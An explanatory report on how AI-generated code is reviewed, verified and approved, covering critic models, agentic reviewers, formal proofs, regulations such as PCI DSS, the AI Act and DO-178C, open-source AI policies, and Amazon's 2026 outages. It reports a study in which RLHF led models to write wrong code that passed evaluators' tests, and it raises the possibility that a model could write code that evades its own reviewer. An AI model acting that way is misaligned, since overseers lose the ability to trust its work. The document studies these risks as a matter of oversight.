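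### A function with a hidden fault

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, give a useful example. A user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the folder /safedir. The answer relied on a check like this one:

```python
def open_safe(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
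        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full_path)
```

A model could truthfully explain that the function works out the file's full path, so nobody can use ".." to leave the folder, and then refuses every path that doesn't start with /safedir. But /safedir-old/passwords.txt also starts with /safedir, so the function opens it even though it is in a different folder. The function could also open a file outside /safedir if someone places a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, inside the folder.

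| Check | What it would probably find |
|---|---|
| Reading the explanation | Nothing, unless the reader notices that "starts with" differs from "is inside" |
| Testing /safedir/a.txt, /etc/passwd and /safedir/../etc/passwd | Nothing, because the function handles all three correctly |
| A model reviewer | Both faults, which OpenAI's trained critic pointed out in ChatGPT's answer |
| A human reviewer | The first fault, if the reviewer has met this mistake before or knows that the server has a folder called /safedir-old |

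The critic suggested comparing whole folder names with Python's commonpath function. In the version above, that would protect /safedir-old but not stop a symbolic link, because neither commonpath nor abspath follows links, so a reviewer who accepts the suggestion still has to check the repair.

### Critics and persuaders in 2024

To train that critic, OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing model critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. McAleese and colleagues then trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to write critiques that contractors rated highly. For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote their own critiques. They could run the code and look things up, and took about 50 minutes per program.

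CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and secondarily because they didn't know particular Python libraries well. CriticGPT had the advantage of training on similar planted bugs. But on code with mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters still preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time, even though people had already found those mistakes once.

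The critic also reported many more nonexistent bugs. When contractors started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments, their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's own and included fewer nonexistent bugs. They deleted comments more often than they added them, so they mainly helped by removing false alarms.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters marked "flawless" answers that low 6% of the time. This comparison exaggerates CriticGPT's benefit because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem.

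Training on human ratings can also make bad code harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. After this training, models wrote partly wrong programs that passed every test the human evaluators had designed. The programs were also less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Unlike Kirchner's sneaky prover, these models had no instructions to mislead. The reward alone led to this behavior, because a wrong program that passes an evaluator's tests can receive as high a reward as a correct one.

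### Model reviewers on real projects

CriticGPT reviewed short, self-contained pieces of code. On larger projects, programmers usually submit a pull request, a proposed change with a title and description, which others review before merging it. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI review agents 1,000 old pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each contained a bug that a person later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and people found the other half only afterwards. The agents could explore the whole project but were not told there was a bug. They got credit if the bug appeared among their five top-ranked comments.

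The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. Opus 4.6 had found 47.7% five months earlier. On 800 more pull requests from one large company's private code, agents did up to 25.5% worse, partly because more of those bugs made sense only to someone who knew the rest of the project. The models may also have done better on the open-source code because they could have seen it in training.

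Agents were weaker on large, mixed changes and on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code. They mostly read and searched, and even the best one ran code in only 9.7% of its turns. Some accepted misleading comments or pull-request descriptions as true. A false explanation can therefore fool a model reviewer as well as a person. For example, the comment "the path is now inside /safedir" above the file function might be enough.

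How many security flaws a review catches depends heavily on the model. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, collected 265 changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Eight frontier models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of them. Adding OpenAI's specialised security tool lowered the share found by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the tool abstained, while adding Anthropic's raised it by 7.7 points but cost more.

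Reviewers need knowledge from outside the code to find some faults. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five planted textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. Other functions broke a professional convention. One scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both the flying hours and the number of flights had passed their limits, although passing either limit should have been enough. The code is valid with either "and" or "or", so a reviewer has to know which one the rule requires. Detection of these convention bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was, but the percentages are rough because each experiment had only five functions.

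### The price of a false alarm

A reviewer that flagged everything would find every bug but be useless, and the tests by Yang, He and colleagues guard against this only by counting at most five comments. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gave models correct and buggy solutions and found that they often rejected correct ones. More elaborate prompts could make this worse, and the models sometimes gave persuasive explanations for wrong rejections.

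OpenAI deliberately accepts missing some bugs to keep false alarms down. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that programmers will stop using a noisy reviewer. They value a comment at:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes $20 of a programmer's time and a false alarm does another $10 of harm. A comment's expected value is its expected savings minus the cost of checking it and the expected harm from a false alarm. For a comment about a spelling mistake that would save $5 and is right half the time, that is 2.50 − 20 − 5, a loss of $22.50. For a comment with only a 5% chance of being right about a $10,000 payment error, it is 500 − 20 − 9.50, a gain of about $470. By this formula, it can be better for a reviewer to stay silent on a hobby project,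 while on payment software it is worth accepting many more false alarms. OpenAI lets developers adjust this balance through written instructions. If a team leaves a cautious reviewer on its default setting, a lack of comments is only weak evidence that the code is correct.

OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole project and run code. In OpenAI's tests, this helped it catch more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms. In use, it commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These rates don't measure accuracy, because an author can ignore a real bug or act on a mistaken comment. An earlier industrial study, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), reported that developers marked 73.8% of automated comments as resolved, but most developers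 noticed only a minor improvement in code quality.

The gap between 46% and 53% might mean that the reviewer is worse at judging generated code. OpenAI's other test also suggests this. When researchers cut the reviewer's thinking budget, its ability to find known bugs declined faster for Codex's code than for people's. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the reviewer could share the writer's blind spots, or the model could learn to write code that avoids its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues conclude from the comment rates that oversight has not weakened much, but acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this.

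### How people read generated code

Programmers may understand code less well when a model writes it for them than when they write it themselves. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 35 students, academics and developers completed one programming task alone and another with a chatbot. They then looked for small faults that the researchers had introduced into the resulting code. On average, people found 11% more faults in code they had written themselves and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well, although weaker programmers may have relied on it more.

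One proposed remedy is to have people read something shorter than the code, such as an assertion. An assertion is a line that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule, so a programmer could review the rule and let the computer enforce it. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people can tell if assertions are correct. They gave 86 Python programmers ten short functions each, with assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Half of the assertions were wrong.

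One assertion in the paper concerns a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. To avoid comparing a number with itself, the assertion skips pairs with equal values, when it should skip only pairs with the same position in the list. If a list contains 2 twice, the function correctly reports a close pair, but the assertion ignores that pair and can raise an error.

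Programmers recognized 74% of correct assertions as correct but only 49% of wrong ones as wrong, about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. If half the assertions were wrong, as in the experiment, only about 59% of those they accepted would be right (74 ÷ (74 + 51)).

The researchers also attached plain-language comments to some assertions, but the comments gave no overall benefit. Inaccurate or incomplete comments lowered the odds of a correct judgement by about 42% compared with accurate ones, yet people were still more confident with them than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). In follow-up sessions, ten developers thought aloud as they worked. They often compared each part of an assertion with the function's description, and Kaufman and Murali think this explains why they miss some errors. For example, every part of the assertion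 about close pairs seems to match something in the description.

Explaining a review may have a different effect from explaining the code. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 people received AI reviews of real code changes with three levels of explanation. The results suggest that more explanation may lead developers to question the AI's recommendation more often. But the study measured agreement, trust and time, so it doesn't show whether developers questioned the recommendations that were wrong.

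Telling people that a model wrote the code doesn't seem to help much either. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 participants as they reviewed code with or without an AI label. They spent longer on the labelled code but did not examine it more thoroughly.

### Proofs about software

A formal proof is a justification that a machine can check, and the proof assistants that mathematicians use also work on programs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. It doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

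The largest demonstration so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work began from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Unlike a fuzz test, which can try only some inputs, a proof can cover all of them up to a limit. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, and Rocq's small core program checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the conditions on the proofs, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds further exclusions.

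| What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library | Other uses of the same libraries |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| No crash, memory error or failed assertion | Wrong results that cause none of these |
| Single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, with all their code in one file | Programs with several threads, code loaded while running, and other processors |
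| A model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory | Faults in real hardware and differences between the model and Linux |

Within those limits, the guarantee is much stronger than any result from a reviewer. The work took a few weeks, and the proofs run to about 180 million lines, too many for anyone to read. According to OpenNET, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Where it had to change a library before it could prove anything, the proof applies only to the repaired version, not to the copies already in use.

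The proofs cover compiled programs, so they don't depend on the compiler being free of bugs. RISC-V is much less common than x86, the family of processors in most PCs and servers. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a complete machine-checked proof for one x86 program running on Linux, which suggests that x86 is not a permanent obstacle to such proofs.

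The function that guards /safedir could be proven never to crash and still open the wrong file. This is a logic bug, because the program breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof could rule this bug out only if somebody first wrote down that every opened file must be inside /safedir. If that person defined "inside" as "the path starts with /safedir", the proof would succeed and the bug would remain.

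When a good description of what a program should do already existed, Claude has proved more than the absence of crashes. For example, it proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard. But few companies have a comparable standard for their refund rules. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the program. They work for a verification firm, which has an interest in the answer, but other evidence supports their argument.

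Ten AI agents built and proved a zlib program in Lean, according to kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers*. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of running it 105 million times on test inputs. The tests found no memory errors in the application code, but they found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one of them in the runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a blockchain that exposed a fault ordinary Claude review had missed, and warns that a proof about a design can miss bugs when the real code differs from the design. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but says that the words "formally verified" do not give him confidence in a system, because people mean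 such different things by them.

Someone still has to read the specification, and they may miss errors in it even though it is shorter than the code. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers accepted about half of the wrong assertions, which were also shorter than the code.

### What a human reviewer adds

The open-source tests give a rough estimate of what a project would lose by dropping human review. The best agent missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and found 64.2% of the bugs they had missed. The value of keeping human reviewers therefore depends on how many bugs they normally catch. The table assumes that both of the agent's rates stay the same and that people review just as carefully when they have an agent.

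| Known bugs that people catch before the merge | Agent alone | People and agent together |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 71% |
| 50% | 72% | 82% |
| 80% | 77% | 93% |

Careless human review adds about 4 percentage points to the share of bugs the agent finds, and good human review adds about 16. The estimate leaves out bugs nobody has found yet. Human reviewers may add more for private code, where agents do worse.

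The assumption that people will stay just as careful is doubtful. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers who started from a ChatGPT review found no more of the planted issues than those who worked alone. ChatGPT had missed more than half of the issues, and the developers who used its review found hardly any that it hadn't listed. Current agents miss fewer issues, so people who follow them will miss fewer too. But if people only confirm what an agent has already said, the values in the right-hand column of the table will fall towards those in the middle column.

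Reviewers' attention is also limited. In a pilot for their experiment, Kaufman and Murali found that programmers began to lose focus after ten short functions, which took less than an hour. Extra AI output can use up more of it. Meta ran a randomised trial, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into suggested code. Reviews took longer because reviewers felt responsible for checking the suggestions as well as the original change. Meta withdrew the tool, then showed the suggestions to the code's author but collapsed them for reviewers, and the delay disappeared.

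The case for human review is therefore strongest where the reviewer knows something that the code and its description don't contain. An aircraft engineer can see that maintenance is due when either limit passes, and a server's administrator may remember the folder called /safedir-old. Asking them to look for memory errors that a proof has already ruled out would waste their time. A good agent and a few tests are probably enough for a low-stakes script. For payment software, there is good reason to keep a human reviewer, because a fifth of the bugs they would catch would otherwise get through. A person's approval is still weak evidence by itself, since the escaped bugs in the open-source tests had all got past whatever human review those projects had.

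The order of work may also matter. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* suggests showing reviewers the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments. They would start without its help, but it could not distract them from a fault it had missed while they wrote those comments.

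## Laws, standards and project rules on human approval of code

A rule on human control can require a person to read code, to approve its release, or only to oversee the system once it is running. These duties are easy to confuse, but a manager can approve a release without reading any of the code, and an operator can have a stop button for software that nobody has read. Most laws and industry standards treat AI-generated code like any other code, though some open-source projects have written rules specifically for it.

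### Oversight of running systems

The EU's AI Act has probably the best-known rule on human oversight, but it doesn't require anyone to read code. Under Article 14(1), providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, states that these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces: nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

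Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed it, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) and other legal notices report. For systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit (Annex III of the Act), the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices (Annex I), artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028.

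Whether Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies depends on what a system does, not on who wrote it. A model that scores people's credit is high-risk even if people wrote all of its code. Using a model to write an ordinary payment program doesn't make the program an AI system.

Since May 2018, Article 22(1) of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law gives the example of an online loan application that is refused automatically. Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Under guidance from European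 data-protection authorities, a token human gesture doesn't count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, but has no duty to look at the program.

### Payment software

Companies that handle card payments must follow PCI DSS, a security standard that the card industry enforces through contracts. The current version, 4.0.1, dates from June 2024 and neither added nor removed requirements, according to the PCI SSC, which publishes it.

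Requirement 6.2.3 obliges a company to review software written by it or for it before release, either manually, with automated tools or both. For manual reviews, requirement 6.2.3.1, reproduced on WithPCI's page, says the reviewer must be someone other than the author and must know about secure coding and how to review code. Management must then review and approve the change. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* explains that someone formally responsible for releases counts as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

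A company that relies entirely on automated review avoids these conditions. Under requirement 6.5.1, authorised parties must still approve every change to its live systems, and the company must document their approval. A person must therefore approve the release, but nobody has to read the code. The standard is stricter for companies that choose human reviewers, which gives them a reason to switch to tools.

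### Medical devices and aircraft

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, was published in 2006 and amended in 2015. It classifies software by the harm it could do (clause 4.3). Software that controls an insulin pump would normally be in Class C, the highest, because a wrong dose can kill. The manufacturer must set criteria for accepting each unit of the code and verify that the unit meets them (clause 5.5). For Class C, the criteria must cover matters such as fault handling and boundary conditions where relevant. But the manufacturer chooses the method of verification, so it can test a unit instead of having someone read it. The standard doesn't require the person who verifies a unit to be someone other than its author. The manufacturer must also approve changes to released software (clause 6.2.4) and verify them (clause 8.2.3).

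American rules used to be firmer about independence. Until 2 February 2026, 21 CFR 820.30(e) required every formal design review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then replaced that regulation with one built on ISO 13485, an international quality standard. Clause 7.3.9 of the standard requires manufacturers to review, verify and approve design changes before implementing them, and to validate them where appropriate. Clause 7.3.5, on design reviews, calls for specialists and people from the functions concerned, but doesn't repeat the old wording about an independent participant. The FDA's 2002 guidance on software validation, which isn't binding, still recommends independent evaluation, especially for higher-risk products (section 4.9).

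The rules for aircraft software come closest to requiring that a second person read the code. American and European regulators accept DO-178C (2011) as a way to show that such software is safe enough to certify. The standard bases the amount of checking on the worst effect a failure could have, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety). For Levels A to C, the developer must review or analyse the source code, including to check that it complies with the detailed requirements (section 6.3.4). At Levels A and B, someone other than the person who wrote the code must do this compliance check.

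DO-178C also allows a tool to achieve the same independence. If nobody verifies the tool's output, the developer first has to qualify the tool by documenting evidence that it does its job reliably (section 12.2). A language model seems unlikely to qualify, since its answers can change from one run to the next. A small proof checker is a much better candidate, and a supplement, DO-333, already lets developers use formal proofs in place of some reviews and tests.

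### General guidance on secure development

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework, SP 800-218. Version 1.1 dates from February 2022, and NIST released a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025. Practice PW.7.1 leaves each organisation to decide whether to use code review, code analysis or both. NIST defines code review as a person looking directly at the code, and code analysis as the use of tools, with or without a person. An organisation that chooses only automated code analysis can therefore follow the framework without anyone reading the code.

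*P.4.1 Security code review* in P-SSCRM, a framework for software supply chains, is stricter. It lists AI-generated code among the code that needs peer review. It also treats a manual check by another programmer as essential for finding deliberately planted vulnerabilities, with tools only as a supplement.

National cyber-security agencies have begun to address generated code directly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026), updated in September, apply to development by people and to what the agency calls AI-assisted, AI-powered and AI-driven development. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a blog post on 24 March 2026 about vibe coding, in which people have a model write software and may not read the result. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports the agency's view that generated code poses "intolerable risks" for many organisations.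 According to The Record, the agency's remedies include tools that write secure code by default and more automated review and testing, which is quite different from asking for more people to read the code. American and Australian agencies issued joint guidance on 1 May 2026 that covers AI agents in general, not just those that write code. A&O Shearman summarises its advice as building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks.

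### Linux, LLVM and QEMU

A model can produce a code change in minutes that an open-source volunteer may then spend hours reviewing. This gives projects a practical reason to care who wrote the code, so their rules require the contributor to read it first.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. The submitter must also add a Signed-off-by line, which AI agents may not do. The line certifies that the person has the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. The separate duty to review matters because the line doesn't certify that the code works.

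The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* says that submitters must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, the maintainers, who decide what goes into each part of the kernel, may reject the work without a detailed review. Contributors should disclose which tools they used, and include the prompts if a few prompts produced most of the code. Spelling fixes and mechanical changes such as renaming a variable are exempt.

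How to disclose AI use has been harder to settle. The rules for Linux 7.0 required an "Assisted-by" tag that named the model. In July 2026, Corbet (2026, *coding-assistants*) circulated a proposal to shorten the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", because the full version advertised AI companies and added little useful information. At least one maintainer was already deleting the tags. Another developer proposed dropping the tag altogether, partly because nobody had a clear use for the data. Pinchart (2026, *Documentation*) replied that the separate guidelines would still require disclosure and that the rules should mention this.

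A revised proposal followed in October. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 had the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that developers need to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. The project had not merged the proposal by 16 October, though the rules on the kernel's documentation site no longer have a section on the tag.

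LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report that maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a change. They would rather read this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes, than store it in the permanent record. The blogger objects that nobody will be able to tell later whether generated code caused a serious defect. This is a real drawback, but a tag was already a poor way to find out, because most users of AI probably left it out.

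LLVM, a project that builds compilers and related tools, calls its policy "human in the loop". Contributors must read and review all generated code before asking anyone else to review it, and be able to answer questions about it. The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable. Contributors must also label contributions that contain a lot of generated content. According to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the project did not need a formal ban on nuisance contributions until models made them more common in 2025.

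LLVM also bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, and review tools that post comments no person has checked. The only exception is a bot that maintains one set of build files. More generally, LLVM expects the benefit of any contribution to outweigh the effort that reviewers put into it.

In *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, Kant (2025) describes the policy of QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, as much stricter than LLVM's, although it allows for exceptions. QEMU declined any contribution it believed to contain AI-generated content, because contributors could not be sure they had the right to submit it. A ban on these grounds would apply even if a contributor had read and understood every line.

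| Rule | Must a person read the code? | Must a person approve the change? | Does it matter who wrote the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | No |
| PCI DSS | Only if the company chooses manual review | Yes | A manual reviewer can't be the author |
| IEC 62304 and ISO 13485 | No, if another method verifies it | Yes | No |
| DO-178C, Levels A and B | Yes, unless a qualified tool or a proof takes over | Yes | For some checks, the verifier can't be the developer |
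| NIST framework | No, tools can check it | The organisation decides | No |
| Linux kernel | Yes, the submitter | Yes | Yes, contributors should disclose AI use |
| LLVM | Yes, the contributor | Yes | Yes, contributors must label generated content |

### A generated change to a payment service

Suppose an AI agent changes a payment service so that it retries a card payment if the bank doesn't answer within ten seconds. Sometimes the first payment has gone through and only the bank's answer is late. The usual protection is to send the same reference number with both attempts, so the bank can recognise the second as a duplicate. But the agent's code generates a new number for each attempt, so some customers pay twice.

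The agent also writes a justification: a slow bank will no longer cause a failed purchase, and separate reference numbers make the attempts easy to tell apart in the company's records. Both statements are true, but the justification omits what happens if the first payment succeeded.

Before releasing the change, the company has to do the following under PCI DSS:

1. Record the reason for the change and its effect on security (6.5.1).
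2. Review the code for vulnerabilities and correct any it finds (6.2.3).
3. Test that the change doesn't weaken security, and have a way to undo it if it fails (6.5.1).
4. Obtain documented approval from an authorised person (6.5.1), or from management if the review was manual (6.2.3.1).

If the company uses an automated reviewer in step 2, only the person who approves the release has to be involved, and that person can rely on the test results and the agent's description.

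The number of people needed for manual review depends on who counts as the author. If the author is the programmer who gave the agent its instructions, a second person must review the code and a third can approve it. If the author is the agent, that programmer could review the code, and two people would be enough. PCI DSS 4.0.1 doesn't specify which reading is correct. Treating the programmer as the author is safer, because a programmer who asked for the retry is likely to judge the code by whether it retries. It also matches LLVM's rule that the contributor is always the author.

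The company could complete all four steps and still release the fault. PCI DSS protects card data, and charging someone twice exposes no data. A reviewer who looks only for vulnerabilities has no reason to ask about the reference numbers. In the EU, the company would also have to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to payment firms since January 2025. Article 9(4)(e) requires them to test, assess and approve all software changes. Article 17 of Regulation 2024/1774, which sets out detailed rules under the Act, requires whoever approves a change to be independent of those who requested and implemented it. These duties cover more than security, but they don't require the approver to read the code. Article 14 of the AI Act wouldn't apply because the service isn't a high-risk AI system, and Article 22 of the GDPR wouldn't apply because the service makes no significant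 decision about the customer.

An insulin-pump controller could have the same fault. If the pump is slow to confirm a dose and the controller resends the command, the patient may get twice the insulin. Here the rules address the relevant danger. Under clause 7.4 of IEC 62304, the manufacturer must analyse whether a change could create a new hazard, and a repeated dose is an obvious one to consider. It must then verify the change and repeat any earlier checks that the change invalidates. In the United States, it may also need new FDA clearance before selling the changed pump if the change could significantly affect safety (21 CFR 807.81(a)(3)). Testing with a simulated pump that confirms doses late would probably expose the fault even if nobody read the code, provided somebody thought to include that test.

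### What a justification can satisfy

An agent's readable justification for a change could serve as the description that PCI DSS requires, once a person has checked it. For a high-risk AI system, clear reasons could help operators interpret its output, as Article 14(4)(c) requires. But operators must also stay aware of the risk of relying too much on the system, and persuasive reasons could make that harder.

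An agent's explanation of its code can't replace a review of the code. NIST's definition of code review requires a person to look directly at the code, so reading only the explanation doesn't qualify. PCI DSS doesn't exclude language models, so a second model could presumably perform an automated review under that standard, but it would have to read the code itself, not just the agent's explanation.

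Data-protection law may also require a justification to be faithful. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions covered by Article 22. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied. A lender that refused a loan because of one factor couldn't satisfy this duty by clearly explaining a different factor, even if that factor would also have justified the refusal.

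Both of the open-source projects that accept generated code give more weight to evidence that someone can rerun than to an explanation. Under the kernel's rules, AI assistants should try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, for any bug that isn't trivial. Maintainers may ignore a report without one, because many unverified reports turn out to be wrong. For LLVM, one example of a strong signal that a contribution is correct is a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves a program's meaning. LLVM also strongly recommends that contributors write their own descriptions of a change rather than use the model's.

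None of these rules sets how many faults a reviewer must catch or how long a review must take. A reviewer who skims 2,000 generated lines with the help of an AI summary may comply with PCI DSS as fully as one who spends a day on them. LLVM tests most directly whether somebody has read the code, because it requires contributors to answer questions about it. A reviewer could ask why each payment attempt gets a new reference number, and a contributor who understood the code would see the problem. But a contributor could paste the question into a model and send back its reply, which LLVM discourages but a reviewer may not be able to detect.

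## How organisations release generated code in practice

In 2026, LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that only 14% said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently, and 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written.

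A Place for Mom, an American company that helps families find care for older relatives, used agents from the start to build its Grace platform, according to AAIF, an industry group for AI agents. In ten months the team opened 3,478 pull requests, about 16 every working day, with the help of a ten-stage review by several agents. It merged 81% of them. The merge rate doesn't show how many of the merged changes had bugs, or whether the 656 unmerged ones were the worst.

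OpenAI also uses a model to review code from its coding agent, Codex. Amazon, by contrast, reportedly asked for more human approval in 2026, though the company disputes much of the press coverage.

### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including one in which shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Eva Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes what the *Financial Times* and CNBC learned from internal documents, along with Amazon's replies. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026) and in a public statement.

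| | Press reports | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the outages | An internal briefing linked a trend of incidents to "Gen-AI assisted changes" | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Senior approval of AI-assisted changes | Now required for junior and mid-level engineers | Not required |
| Meeting about the outages | A "deep dive" into what had gone wrong | A routine weekly review |

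The *Financial Times* saw two versions of a document for the meeting. The first named generative AI as a factor in the incidents, but somebody deleted this before the meeting. The deletion doesn't show who is right, because the deleted text could have been an embarrassing fact or an unsupported guess. Amazon also says the newspaper corrected some of its initial claims. The senior-approval rule is therefore unconfirmed.

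Amazon also reportedly began a 90-day "code safety reset". NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, reports that it covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* gives ordering and payments as examples of such systems. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that temporary practices would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site.

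Amazon's denial and the account of the reset could both be accurate. Amazon denied adding approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Extra checks on every change to a payment system would apply to those engineers whether or not they had used AI.

Deciding which code to check by the system it belongs to, rather than by who wrote it, has practical advantages. Nobody has to establish whether a model wrote a particular line, and engineers can't avoid the check by not mentioning that they used one. The checks also match the potential harm, since charging a customer twice does the same harm whoever wrote the code. The main weakness is that a change to a minor system can break an important one that depends on it, so a company has to know these dependencies before it can assign systems to tiers.

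### Two incidents at Amazon

In the one March incident that Amazon connects to AI, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated page on an internal wiki. The incident did not involve faulty generated code. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems allowed the engineer's mistake to have a broader impact than it should have.

Reading the generated code could not have caught this fault. Reading the tool's reasoning might have, if it mentioned the wiki page and the reader knew the page was old. But a checker that tested only whether the advice followed from the page could have accepted the advice. Someone had to compare the page with the system it described. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. Limiting how far one engineer's mistake can spread would help whether the bad advice comes from a tool or a colleague.

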